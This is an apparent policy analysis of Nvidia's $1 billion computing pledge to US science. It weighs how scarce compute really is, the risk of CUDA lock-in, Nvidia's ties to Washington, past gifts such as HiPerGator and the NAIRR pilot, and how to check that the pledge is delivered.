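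Such requests probably overstate the shortage. Winners get the hours free, so applicants have little reason to ask for less than they could use, and some ask for extra because they expect reviewers to trim the request. The competitions also attract people whose work already depends on very large machines, so they provide little evidence about need in a chemistry department where most groups have never trained a model.

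Survey evidence is more mixed. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions about the computing available to them. About two-thirds rated their satisfaction at three out of five or lower, which suggests a shortage, although the sample is small and a three could mean "good enough".

*The Main Resource is the Human* (Musser et al., 2023) surveyed more than 400 AI researchers for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It found that most were not held back mainly by computing, and that a shortage of talented people was often the greater problem. AI research has needed much more computing since then, so the balance may have changed. Both surveys asked people who study AI itself. A physicist who wants to use an existing model may need far less computing, or may need it for simulations that neither survey covered.

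The Energy Department could measure the need for computing more directly by asking a sample of the teams that missed out on the first Genesis Mission awards to choose between $100,000 in compute credits and smaller amounts of cash. Some of the teams would then receive what they chose. Nvidia's computing would be meeting a real shortage if most teams preferred the credits to $80,000 in cash. If most would rather have $30,000 in cash, the companies could do more for science by paying for people.

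## What Nvidia stands to gain

Nvidia's pledge could be good business even if it changes very few buying decisions, because a small increase in sales would recover its cost. If Nvidia gives away spare hardware that costs about $252 million to make, the gross profit on $337 million of additional sales would cover that cost. If it paid the whole $1 billion in cash, it would need about $1.34 billion of additional sales, or 0.3% of a year's revenue at its latest pace.

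### From free computing to a purchase order

Nvidia stands to gain most directly through CUDA. A doctoral student who gets free time on Nvidia's GPUs will probably learn to program them with CUDA, because it has the most courses, examples and libraries. The student writes a simulation, and the research group keeps adding to it after the student leaves. When the group later applies for a new server, it asks for Nvidia hardware because its program runs on it. The university's computing centre considers such requests when it plans its next cluster. By then, the former student may be working for a company that buys far more GPUs than the university.

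The gift will often do little to tie researchers to Nvidia's chips. Many scientists only run programs that other people wrote, and most AI researchers use tools such as PyTorch, which let them work without writing code for a particular chip. A group that has used CUDA for ten years will not become much more dependent on it because of a gift.

Scientists can also come to depend on Nvidia without writing CUDA code. Nvidia describes its products for life scientists as a full stack, from hardware and libraries up to AI models and small online services. A biologist who builds a drug-screening process from these pieces may find it hard to replace any one of them. If free licences expired, a laboratory with 64 GPUs would have to pay $288,000 a year, at the $4,500 per GPU per year assumed earlier, or rebuild its process with other software.

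### Moving a program to another company's chips

AMD designed its programming system, HIP, to look much like CUDA. A free tool replaces most CUDA commands with their HIP equivalents, and the resulting code can run on both AMD and Nvidia chips. Intel uses SYCL, an open standard, and has estimated that its translation tool typically converts 90 to 95% of CUDA code automatically. At that rate, people would still have to fix 2,500 to 5,000 lines of a 50,000-line CUDA program.

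Those lines are often the hardest. Nvidia's GPUs process threads (parallel strands of a calculation) in groups of 32, while AMD's data-centre chips have generally used groups of 64. Code that assumes 32 may run slowly on AMD's chips or give wrong answers. The programmers must also find substitutes for Nvidia's libraries and retune the most heavily used loops. They then have to check the results, which can differ slightly even when the program is correct, because the chips may add the same numbers in a different order.

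Moving a code from ordinary processors to GPUs for Oak Ridge's Titan took one to three person-years, of which 70 to 80% went into restructuring. A team doesn't have to repeat most of the restructuring when it switches from one GPU to another. This suggests that switching would take roughly 0.2 to 0.9 person-years, or $50,000 to $225,000 if a person-year costs $250,000.

The cost of moving code matters much more to a small group than to a large laboratory. Suppose a university group spends $50,000 a year on computing and plans four years ahead. If moving its code from Nvidia's chips to AMD's costs $100,000, the group would save money only if AMD charged less than half of Nvidia's price for the same performance. A national laboratory that buys a $500 million supercomputer could move 50 codes at $225,000 each for $11.3 million, about 2% of the machine's price.

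The laboratory's actual cost can be much higher. The Energy Department spent $1.8 billion over seven years on its Exascale Computing Project, which prepared software for the first exascale machines, none of which used Nvidia's GPUs. Much of that money paid for new scientific methods and shared libraries, so the total overstates the cost of leaving Nvidia. But the department could spread the expense over many users and three very large machines, which a single professor can't do. Universities, the first group Nvidia named in its pledge, are therefore more at risk of becoming dependent on the company than the national laboratories are.

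Portable programming tools reduce the problem. With Kokkos, which Sandia National Laboratories developed, a scientist writes a loop once and the library produces a version for Nvidia, AMD or Intel chips. Lawrence Livermore's RAJA does a similar job. The portable version may be slower than one that an expert has tuned for a particular chip, and somebody still has to test it on each type of machine. For a new program, though, using these tools takes far less work than rewriting the code later.

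AI is also making CUDA code easier to translate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (September 2026) estimated that the best closed models could do software tasks that would take a person eight to 12 hours, and models have improved since then. They are well suited to translating CUDA code because the new program's results can be checked against the original's. If translation becomes easy enough, CUDA will tie researchers to Nvidia much less by 2031 than it does today.

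### AMD's rival offer

AMD has the same commercial interest in its $500 million pledge, and perhaps a stronger one. Each scientific code that runs well on AMD's chips makes the next customer less nervous about choosing them. Scientists already have a reason to adapt their code, since anyone who wants time on laboratory machines like Frontier or Lux needs a program that runs on AMD's GPUs.

The pledges from Nvidia and AMD could partly offset each other's tendency to lock researchers in. A team with credits from both companies can compare their chips on its own problem and has a reason to keep its code portable. But if the Genesis Mission Consortium matches one group with Nvidia and another with AMD, each group may end up tied to its donor.

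Intel, the third supplier, is less independent of Nvidia than it used to be. Nvidia listed a planned $5 billion investment in Intel among its American commitments for 2025, and the two companies are developing data-centre products together. They may still compete hard, but Nvidia can now profit from some of the sales it loses to Intel.

### Cloud providers that serve the government

The cloud part of the pledge has the clearest link to Nvidia's sales. In 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in total. All four rent out Nvidia's GPUs, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft also design their own AI chips, which compete with Nvidia's in their data centres.

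A provider that does government work generally needs federal security approval for its service, and may have to run sensitive work in separate data centres with specially cleared staff. These centres have fewer customers to share the cost of new equipment, so Nvidia's support could bring newer chips to them sooner. That would benefit scientists at the national laboratories as well as Nvidia, because a provider that has installed and secured one company's GPUs has a reason to order more of them.

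Smaller providers depend more on Nvidia. CoreWeave, which built its business on renting out Nvidia's GPUs, set up a unit for federal customers in October 2025. Nvidia was already a shareholder in CoreWeave and invested another $2 billion in January 2026. It has also backed Crusoe and Emerald AI, two of the eleven companies that made pledges in October.

CRN's *The 10 Biggest Nvidia News Stories Of 2025* (2025) places Nvidia's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic among the industry's "circular deals", in which suppliers sometimes invest in their own customers. Including these two, at least four of the other ten companies on the October list have had investments or investment agreements with Nvidia. Together they pledged $500 million. The list therefore contains fewer independent supporters than it seems to, although these ties don't make the companies' contributions any less useful to scientists.

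A circular deal could also make the pledge very cheap for Nvidia. It would own shares in the provider and profit from any equipment the provider bought from it.

A provider that Nvidia supports can still use other companies' chips. Oracle, Nvidia's partner at Argonne, also works with AMD on Lux at Oak Ridge. The public would have more reason to worry if Nvidia's help required the provider to use only Nvidia GPUs for government customers.

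### Where the laboratories' AI use may go

Darío Gil estimates that about 75% of the national laboratories' tokens would have to come from hosted open models to keep costs down, which suggests how large that business could become. His figure is for planning and doesn't measure current use. According to EconoTimes, Gil wants the laboratories to adapt existing models with their own data and specialist knowledge instead of building leading models themselves.

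In September Mozilla found that the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on a widely used index and cost 60% as much. If the laboratories bought 75% of their tokens at the lower price and the rest at the full price, they would spend 30% less than if they used only the closed model. They could save more by using small models for simple tasks.

Google runs its closed models on its own chips, and Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia. Most companies that host open models rent or own Nvidia GPUs, so a move towards open models would probably give Nvidia a larger share of the computing. But anyone can download an open model and run it on AMD's hardware, which makes this advantage easier to lose.

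If each of the laboratories' 40,000 scientists and engineers used 10 million tokens a day and a GPU could process 2,000 tokens a second, the open models' share of that use would require roughly 1,700 GPUs. At $30,000 each, those would cost about $52 million. Ten times the use would require about $520 million of GPUs, only around 0.1% of Nvidia's annual revenue. Nvidia would gain more if other research organisations and companies copied how the laboratories work.

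Nvidia has also announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish and download open models, for about $12.9 billion. As the owner, it could give more prominence to models it has tuned for its own chips. It would find it harder to keep laboratories from using other models, since developers can publish the same files elsewhere. Meta, for example, wrote in July about Genesis Mission projects that use its models, including work at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

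According to Mozilla, Washington debated banning open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban could have ruined Gil's plan for controlling costs, and Nvidia would have lost some chip customers.

### Chip exports and Nvidia's dealings with Washington

Nvidia needs the US government's permission to sell its more powerful AI chips to China. In July 2025 Huang met President Trump and other policymakers in Washington, then officials in Beijing. Nvidia announced that it would resume sales of the H20, which it had designed to comply with earlier American limits. The following month the White House announced a deal that let Nvidia and AMD sell chips in China if the US government received 15% of the sales. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal divided Congress because members generally saw sales of advanced chips to China as a security risk.

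Trump approved exports of the stronger H200 that December, but his approval has not guaranteed Nvidia any sales. By March 2026 Nvidia had Chinese orders and was restarting production, but hadn't delivered any of the chips, according to Semafor's *Nvidia restarts H200 chip manufacturing for China* (2026). In May Huang said Nvidia had "largely conceded" China's AI chip market to the Chinese company Huawei, according to a CNBC report carried by Ubirata Online (2026).

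Government decisions can be worth far more to Nvidia than the amount it pledged. One per cent of its revenue at the latest pace is about $4.6 billion a year, 23 times the pledge's stated annual value. Nvidia therefore has reason to want good relations with any administration, but that doesn't show why it made the pledge. Nor does the timing, because the company has so much business with Washington that almost any date would have fallen close to some government decision.

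The same caution applies to the executive order of September 29 that renamed AI "super intelligence". Technology leaders agreed at about the same time to regulate themselves, according to a HotHardware report that Lilly cites. If that agreement headed off stricter rules, chip makers could benefit whether or not they had given anything to science. Nvidia gave up nothing by using the government's new term, and other technology companies have adopted it too, 杨 writes.

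### The medal, the resignation and the return

Trump awarded Huang the National Medal of Science at the summit where Nvidia announced its pledge. The citation credits Huang with turning the GPU into a general-purpose computing architecture, according to Constantin's *Trump gives Musk, Huang, Su and Brin the National Medal of Science* (2026). Newtalk's *川普頒美最高科學榮譽 讚馬斯克將「科幻小說變成現實」* (2026) reports that Trump called Huang a remarkable man who had laid the foundation for the explosion of super intelligence. Past winners have mostly been academics and research scientists, so an award to the head of a large company is unusual.

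The other recipients make it harder to see Huang's medal as a reward for the pledge. Elon Musk received the same medal, and Michael Dell and Microsoft's Satya Nadella received the equivalent medal for technology, although none of their companies were on the October list. AMD and Google were on the list, and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin received the same medal as Huang. But Huang's work on GPUs is a real achievement, and scientists had used GPUs for almost two decades.

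Huang resigned a month later, after news reports described his personal conduct, including a relationship with a woman whom US intelligence agencies suspected of spying for China, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). Huang disputes that she was a Chinese agent. Nvidia's shares fell sharply, and the board at first ruled out his return, according to Tangermann's *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting and Chastised Them to Reinstate* (2026).

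On November 23, less than two weeks after Jensen Huang resigned, Nvidia announced that its board had voted unanimously to reinstate him. Trump had phoned into a board meeting to argue for it, according to a Semafor report cited by Mollman (*Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*, 2026). Nvidia said that input from senior government officials, whom it didn't name, had made the board confident that Huang's return posed no national security risk. The shares rose more than 30% that day. Asked whether their earlier fall had influenced him, Trump said "Probably so" but added that the long term mattered more (Gioino, *'Totally involved'*, 2026).

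These events show how much the government's goodwill can be worth to Nvidia, though they came after the pledge and so can't explain it. They may also make it awkward for the Energy Department to complain if Nvidia falls behind on the pledge, because the president personally defended the company's chief executive.

Congress is less friendly. Huang declined an earlier request from Senator Elizabeth Warren to testify about AI and export controls (Feedbagel's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declines Senate testimony request from Sen. Warren*). In June 2026 he told shareholders that data centres built with smuggled chips were a dead end because their owners couldn't get support or repairs from Nvidia (The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end*, 2026).

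He did testify at a Senate hearing on December 3. Lawmakers from both parties have been investigating whether restricted American AI chips reached China, Mollman reports, and federal authorities were still looking into Nvidia's business practices when he returned as chief executive. A new export rule or a penalty could change how willing Nvidia is to donate over the next five years.

### The case for a shared interest

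Nvidia is open about expecting to benefit. When it joined the Genesis Mission, it said it aimed to keep American AI "both the leader and the standard" around the world. Nvidia's chips run much of that AI, so the company gains if American AI becomes the standard. Huang told shareholders in June that national security would come first if it conflicted with a commercial opportunity. Nvidia said in 2024 that it wins on merit and that customers can choose whatever suits them best, in response to the charge that it dominates the market unfairly.

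Companies gave universities equipment for commercial reasons long before AI became a large business. In the 1950s IBM offered universities a 60% discount on its 650 computer if they taught courses in both scientific computing and business data processing. IBM gained future customers and trained programmers, and the universities got their first computers years before most could have afforded one at full price. If the universities had refused the discount because IBM stood to profit, computer science might have developed more slowly.

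MIT's Project Athena is an even better precedent. From 1983, IBM and its competitor Digital Equipment Corporation supplied the university with computers, staff and money worth tens of millions of dollars. Their motives were commercial, but MIT had two donors and insisted that students be able to use the same programs on both companies' machines, so its staff wrote software that didn't depend on either. That software included the X Window System for graphics and the Kerberos system for checking users' identities, which both spread around the world and outlasted Digital.

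Researchers also gain from Nvidia's popularity. A CUDA programmer can find answers to most problems online, reuse code from thousands of other groups, and get a well-paid job outside the university. A group that chose a less common chip to stay independent might spend months fixing problems that Nvidia's users solved years ago. For many groups, these benefits justify depending on Nvidia, provided they know about the dependence when they accept the gift.

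### How to tell whether a gift narrows choice

The terms of a gift would be the first evidence. A donor could forbid recipients from publishing comparisons with other chips, or require them to use its GPUs for later work. It could instead let them spend part of the credits on making their code run on other chips. The Energy Department has made a good start by setting the condition that products for the Genesis Mission should not depend on one company's chips. Nvidia could meet that condition by testing its models on AMD's hardware and publishing the results.

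Recipients' later purchases would be stronger evidence if compared with those of similar universities that received no gift. Suppose Nvidia supplied 80% of recipients' GPUs both before the gift and five years later, while its share at the other universities fell from 80% to 65% because AMD's chips had become a better buy. The gift would then probably have kept recipients from switching. If recipients instead switched just as often as the others and produced more good research, Nvidia's commercial interest would have done science no harm.

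## Checking whether the pledge is kept

Three of Nvidia's earlier gifts to American research are useful precedents for the $1 billion pledge. One went to a single university, one to a federal programme with hundreds of users, and one to a nonprofit that builds AI models. It is much easier to confirm that Nvidia delivered the gift to the university than the other two.

### The University of Florida's supercomputer

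In July 2020 the University of Florida announced a $70 million plan for AI research and teaching, centred on a new supercomputer. Nvidia promised $25 million in hardware, software, training and services, and the university contributed $20 million. Chris Malachowsky, a Florida graduate who co-founded Nvidia, gave the other $25 million from his own money, which is separate from Nvidia's contribution.

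The machine, HiPerGator AI, had 140 of Nvidia's DGX A100 computers. It was running by early 2021 and ranked 22nd on the TOP500 list that June. Nvidia advertised each computer at $199,000, so the 140 would have cost about $28 million before networking and storage. The stated value of the gift was therefore plausible at list prices. The training and services are harder to trace because no public ranking measures them.

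Hardware also wears out or falls behind. In 2024 the university's trustees approved $24 million for a replacement, again built from Nvidia's computers.

### The National AI Research Resource

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot is the closest match to the October pledge, because Nvidia gave mainly computing and a federal programme shared it out among scientists. In January 2024 the company promised $30 million in technology over two years, according to NVIDIA's *US National Science Foundation Launches National AI Research Resource Pilot*. FedTech's *When It Comes to Integrating AI Into Agencies’ Work* (2024) includes a spokesperson's breakdown.

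| Item | Stated value | Implied price |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 node-months on DGX Cloud, Nvidia's rented computing service | $24 million | $24,000 per node-month |
| 1,000 licences for AI Enterprise software | $4.5 million | $4,500 per licence |
| Courses, hackathons and workshops | About $1.5 million | Not given |

None of it was cash. A node here is a computer with eight GPUs, so the price is about $4.11 per GPU-hour. Nvidia advertised a node from $36,999 a month when it launched DGX Cloud in 2023, which suggests that it valued the computing at a discount. It seems to have counted the software at the full list price for one GPU for one year.

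The computing was a serious contribution. CSET, Georgetown University's centre for technology policy, used NAIRR's public list of projects to estimate how much computing the pilot had allocated by mid-2024 on six public systems. The answer was about 3.2 × 10²⁴ calculations. By the same method, Nvidia's 1,000 node-months would provide roughly twice as much with A100 GPUs, or five times as much with the newer H100s. (Both figures assume that every chip runs at full speed all the time, which CSET notes is uncommon.)

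It is less clear how much of this scientists received. In June 2026 Nvidia reported that the pilot had supported over 700 projects, but that is the total for the whole programme. Each project on Nvidia's computers got at least four nodes for at least a month, so 1,000 node-months could have served at most 250 projects. The company describes three of them. The National Science Foundation's *NAIRR at 2 years* counts 28 private contributors, and more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, but does not break down the teams and students by contributor. It describes five projects but identifies the computer for only one, which used a public machine in Illinois.

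Access may also have taken longer than planned. Nvidia expected researchers to start using its resources as early as April 2024. *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research* (Bruch, 2024) reports that the National Science Foundation was still arranging support for these researchers that December. The grant paid the San Diego centre to help research groups set up their systems on DGX Cloud and monitor how well they ran. Nvidia also provided technical help, but public money funded part of the work that made the gift usable.

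Bruch describes the intended users as projects that need a 32-node cluster for weeks or months. Even if it were never idle, one such cluster would take 31 months to supply 1,000 node-months, seven months longer than the two years of Nvidia's promise. The company may have run more than one. A published count of the node-months researchers used would show whether Nvidia delivered the full amount.

### The open science models

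Nvidia has backed open models at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) since August 2025, and the models also have $75 million from the National Science Foundation. MeriTalk reports that they will first be used to find new materials and predict what proteins do.

An early report described Nvidia's HGX B300 computers as an addition to its $77 million, but the project's total of $152 million leaves no separate amount for them. The computers may therefore be part of the $77 million, which would make Nvidia's cash contribution smaller than it first appeared.

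The foundation's award database can show when the government's half goes out, but it doesn't cover Nvidia's half. The Olmo 3 language models that Ai2 released in November 2025 don't prove delivery either, because Ai2 trained them on H100 GPUs, an older type than the B300. A statement from Ai2 that the new computers are running would be better evidence, as would its tax return. American nonprofits have to report the value of donated goods and how they set it. But they don't have to count the free use of somebody else's computers as a donation, so the return could omit a gift of cloud time.

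### The October pledge by early December 2026

There is much less public evidence so far that the October pledge is being carried out. Neither the reports of the announcement nor EconoTimes's summary of Nvidia's December post names a recipient, an amount delivered or a call for proposals. The closest thing to a call is Nvidia's invitation to scientists to work with it, for which Constantin mentions no deadline or selection rules. Nvidia is involved in many of the 278 projects that the Department of Energy selected in July, but the accounts don't connect that work with the $1 billion. Some universities may already be receiving help without having announced it.

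The computing may also not be available when scientists want it. The day after the summit, 凤凰网's *英伟达、AMD、OpenAI等巨头承诺24亿美元，特朗普政府借AI推动联邦科研* (2026) pointed out that large cloud providers were already short of capacity and charging high prices, and that nobody had explained how the companies would reserve the promised computing for researchers. A credit pays for GPU time but doesn't oblige a busy provider to have a GPU free unless the terms require it.

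Eight weeks is too short to conclude that anything has gone wrong. NAIRR began on January 24, 2024, and the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) promised public descriptions of the first projects from May 6, 103 days later. At that pace, the first recipients of Nvidia's October pledge would be made public around January 19, 2027. NAIRR had a head start because it could use public supercomputers that were already running.

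If Nvidia delivers the pledge on an even schedule, $200 million of help would be in use by October 2027. If there is no list of recipients by then, that would be a good reason to doubt that the pledge is being kept. There should be plenty of possible recipients, since Darío Gil expects 15 agencies to bring their own money and researchers to the Genesis Mission's platform during 2027.

### A procedure for checking

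The order of these checks matters, because nobody can measure delivery without first knowing what Nvidia agreed to deliver.

1. Find the agreement. The memorandum that Nvidia signed with the Department of Energy in December 2025 was only a statement of intent. A binding document is more likely to be with a university, a national laboratory or the Genesis Mission Consortium, whose tasks include "executing agreements", according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026). A freedom-of-information request might produce any copy the department holds, perhaps with the commercial terms blacked out. Nvidia's next annual report, due in early 2027, is worth reading too. But $1 billion over five years is small for the company, so an omission there would prove little.

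2. Find the recipients. University announcements will probably be the first record. Universities must report large foreign gifts to the federal government, but not domestic ones, so no official register will fill the gaps. The Consortium could publish a list of projects, as NAIRR did. Federal databases such as USAspending list government awards, and a checker who used them alone would mistake grant winners for recipients of Nvidia's help.

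3. Add up the yearly amounts. The Consortium plans annual member meetings, which would be a natural occasion to report them, and Nvidia may include some in its own reports on corporate giving. The department has said the Consortium will track "project successes", but a list of successes would not show how much each company had delivered. Totals that mix promises with deliveries are a common problem, as is announcing the same sum again in a later year. If Nvidia delivers at an even pace, about $540 million will still be due when the present administration leaves office in January 2029.

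4. Find the prices. The agreement should state them, and a nonprofit's tax return may show how it valued donated equipment. A donor can make a gift look larger by keeping an old price after the market has fallen. If Nvidia still counted a GPU-hour at the $4.11 implied by its NAIRR gift, $200 million would cover 48.7 million hours. At October's market price of $2.74 for an H100, scientists could buy that many for about $133 million. Part of the difference may be fair, since DGX Cloud comes with software and support.

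5. Measure the use. Cloud providers record how many hours each customer runs, and the Consortium could require them to publish totals. Allocation lists are the next best source, but they show what scientists were entitled to use, whether or not they used it. They can also have holes. CSET found about 3.3 million GPU-hours or node-hours on NAIRR's list, and had to leave out 750,000 of them because the list didn't assign them to a particular system.

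6. Look for published results. Scientists usually name their sources of computing in the acknowledgements of a paper, and the Energy Department's OSTI database collects the research it funds. The danger here is to credit Nvidia with everything a project achieved.

One of the NAIRR projects that Nvidia describes shows why crediting results to the company needs care. A University of Michigan team built MIST, a set of AI models of molecules, on a cluster of 40 Nvidia GPUs. The team also used 200,000 GPU-hours on Polaris, a public supercomputer at Argonne, which is equivalent to running the 40 GPUs nonstop for almost seven months. Polaris has Nvidia chips too, but the public bought them, so those hours were not a gift from the company.

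The other project, at Boston University, uses a language model to help write reports on disease outbreaks. Ioannis Paschalidis, who directs the university's Hariri Institute for Computing, says a report that used to take experts several hours now takes about two minutes. That could be very useful in an outbreak, but one would also want to know how many errors the experts find in the reports.

### Unused credits and double counting

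Suppose Nvidia offers $200 million in compute credits in one year and scientists use 60% of them. They have received $120 million of computing at list price. If Nvidia's list price is $4.11 per GPU-hour and the market price is $2.74, the scientists could have bought the same hours for $80 million.

Nvidia could then count the remaining $80 million in credits twice. If it lets scientists keep them and includes them in another "$200 million" offer the next year, the two announcements would add up to $400 million, but the company would have issued only $320 million in credits.

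The Genesis Mission's grants create another way to count the same help twice. As Wilkinson notes, large teams needed a private partner to apply for the department's $293 million. Suppose a team's application includes an Nvidia engineer for three years, worth $1.5 million at the rate assumed earlier. If the department reports that as partner support for the project and Nvidia also counts it towards the $1 billion, adding the two totals would count the engineer's time as $3 million of help. A checker should therefore record each item once, with the recipient's name and the dates, before adding up the total.

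Low use does not always mean that Nvidia has failed to deliver. Two universities might each use 60% of their credits, one because the provider had no free machines for months and the other because the only student who could run the program had left. Only the first would have a complaint against Nvidia or the provider, since the second received what it was promised.
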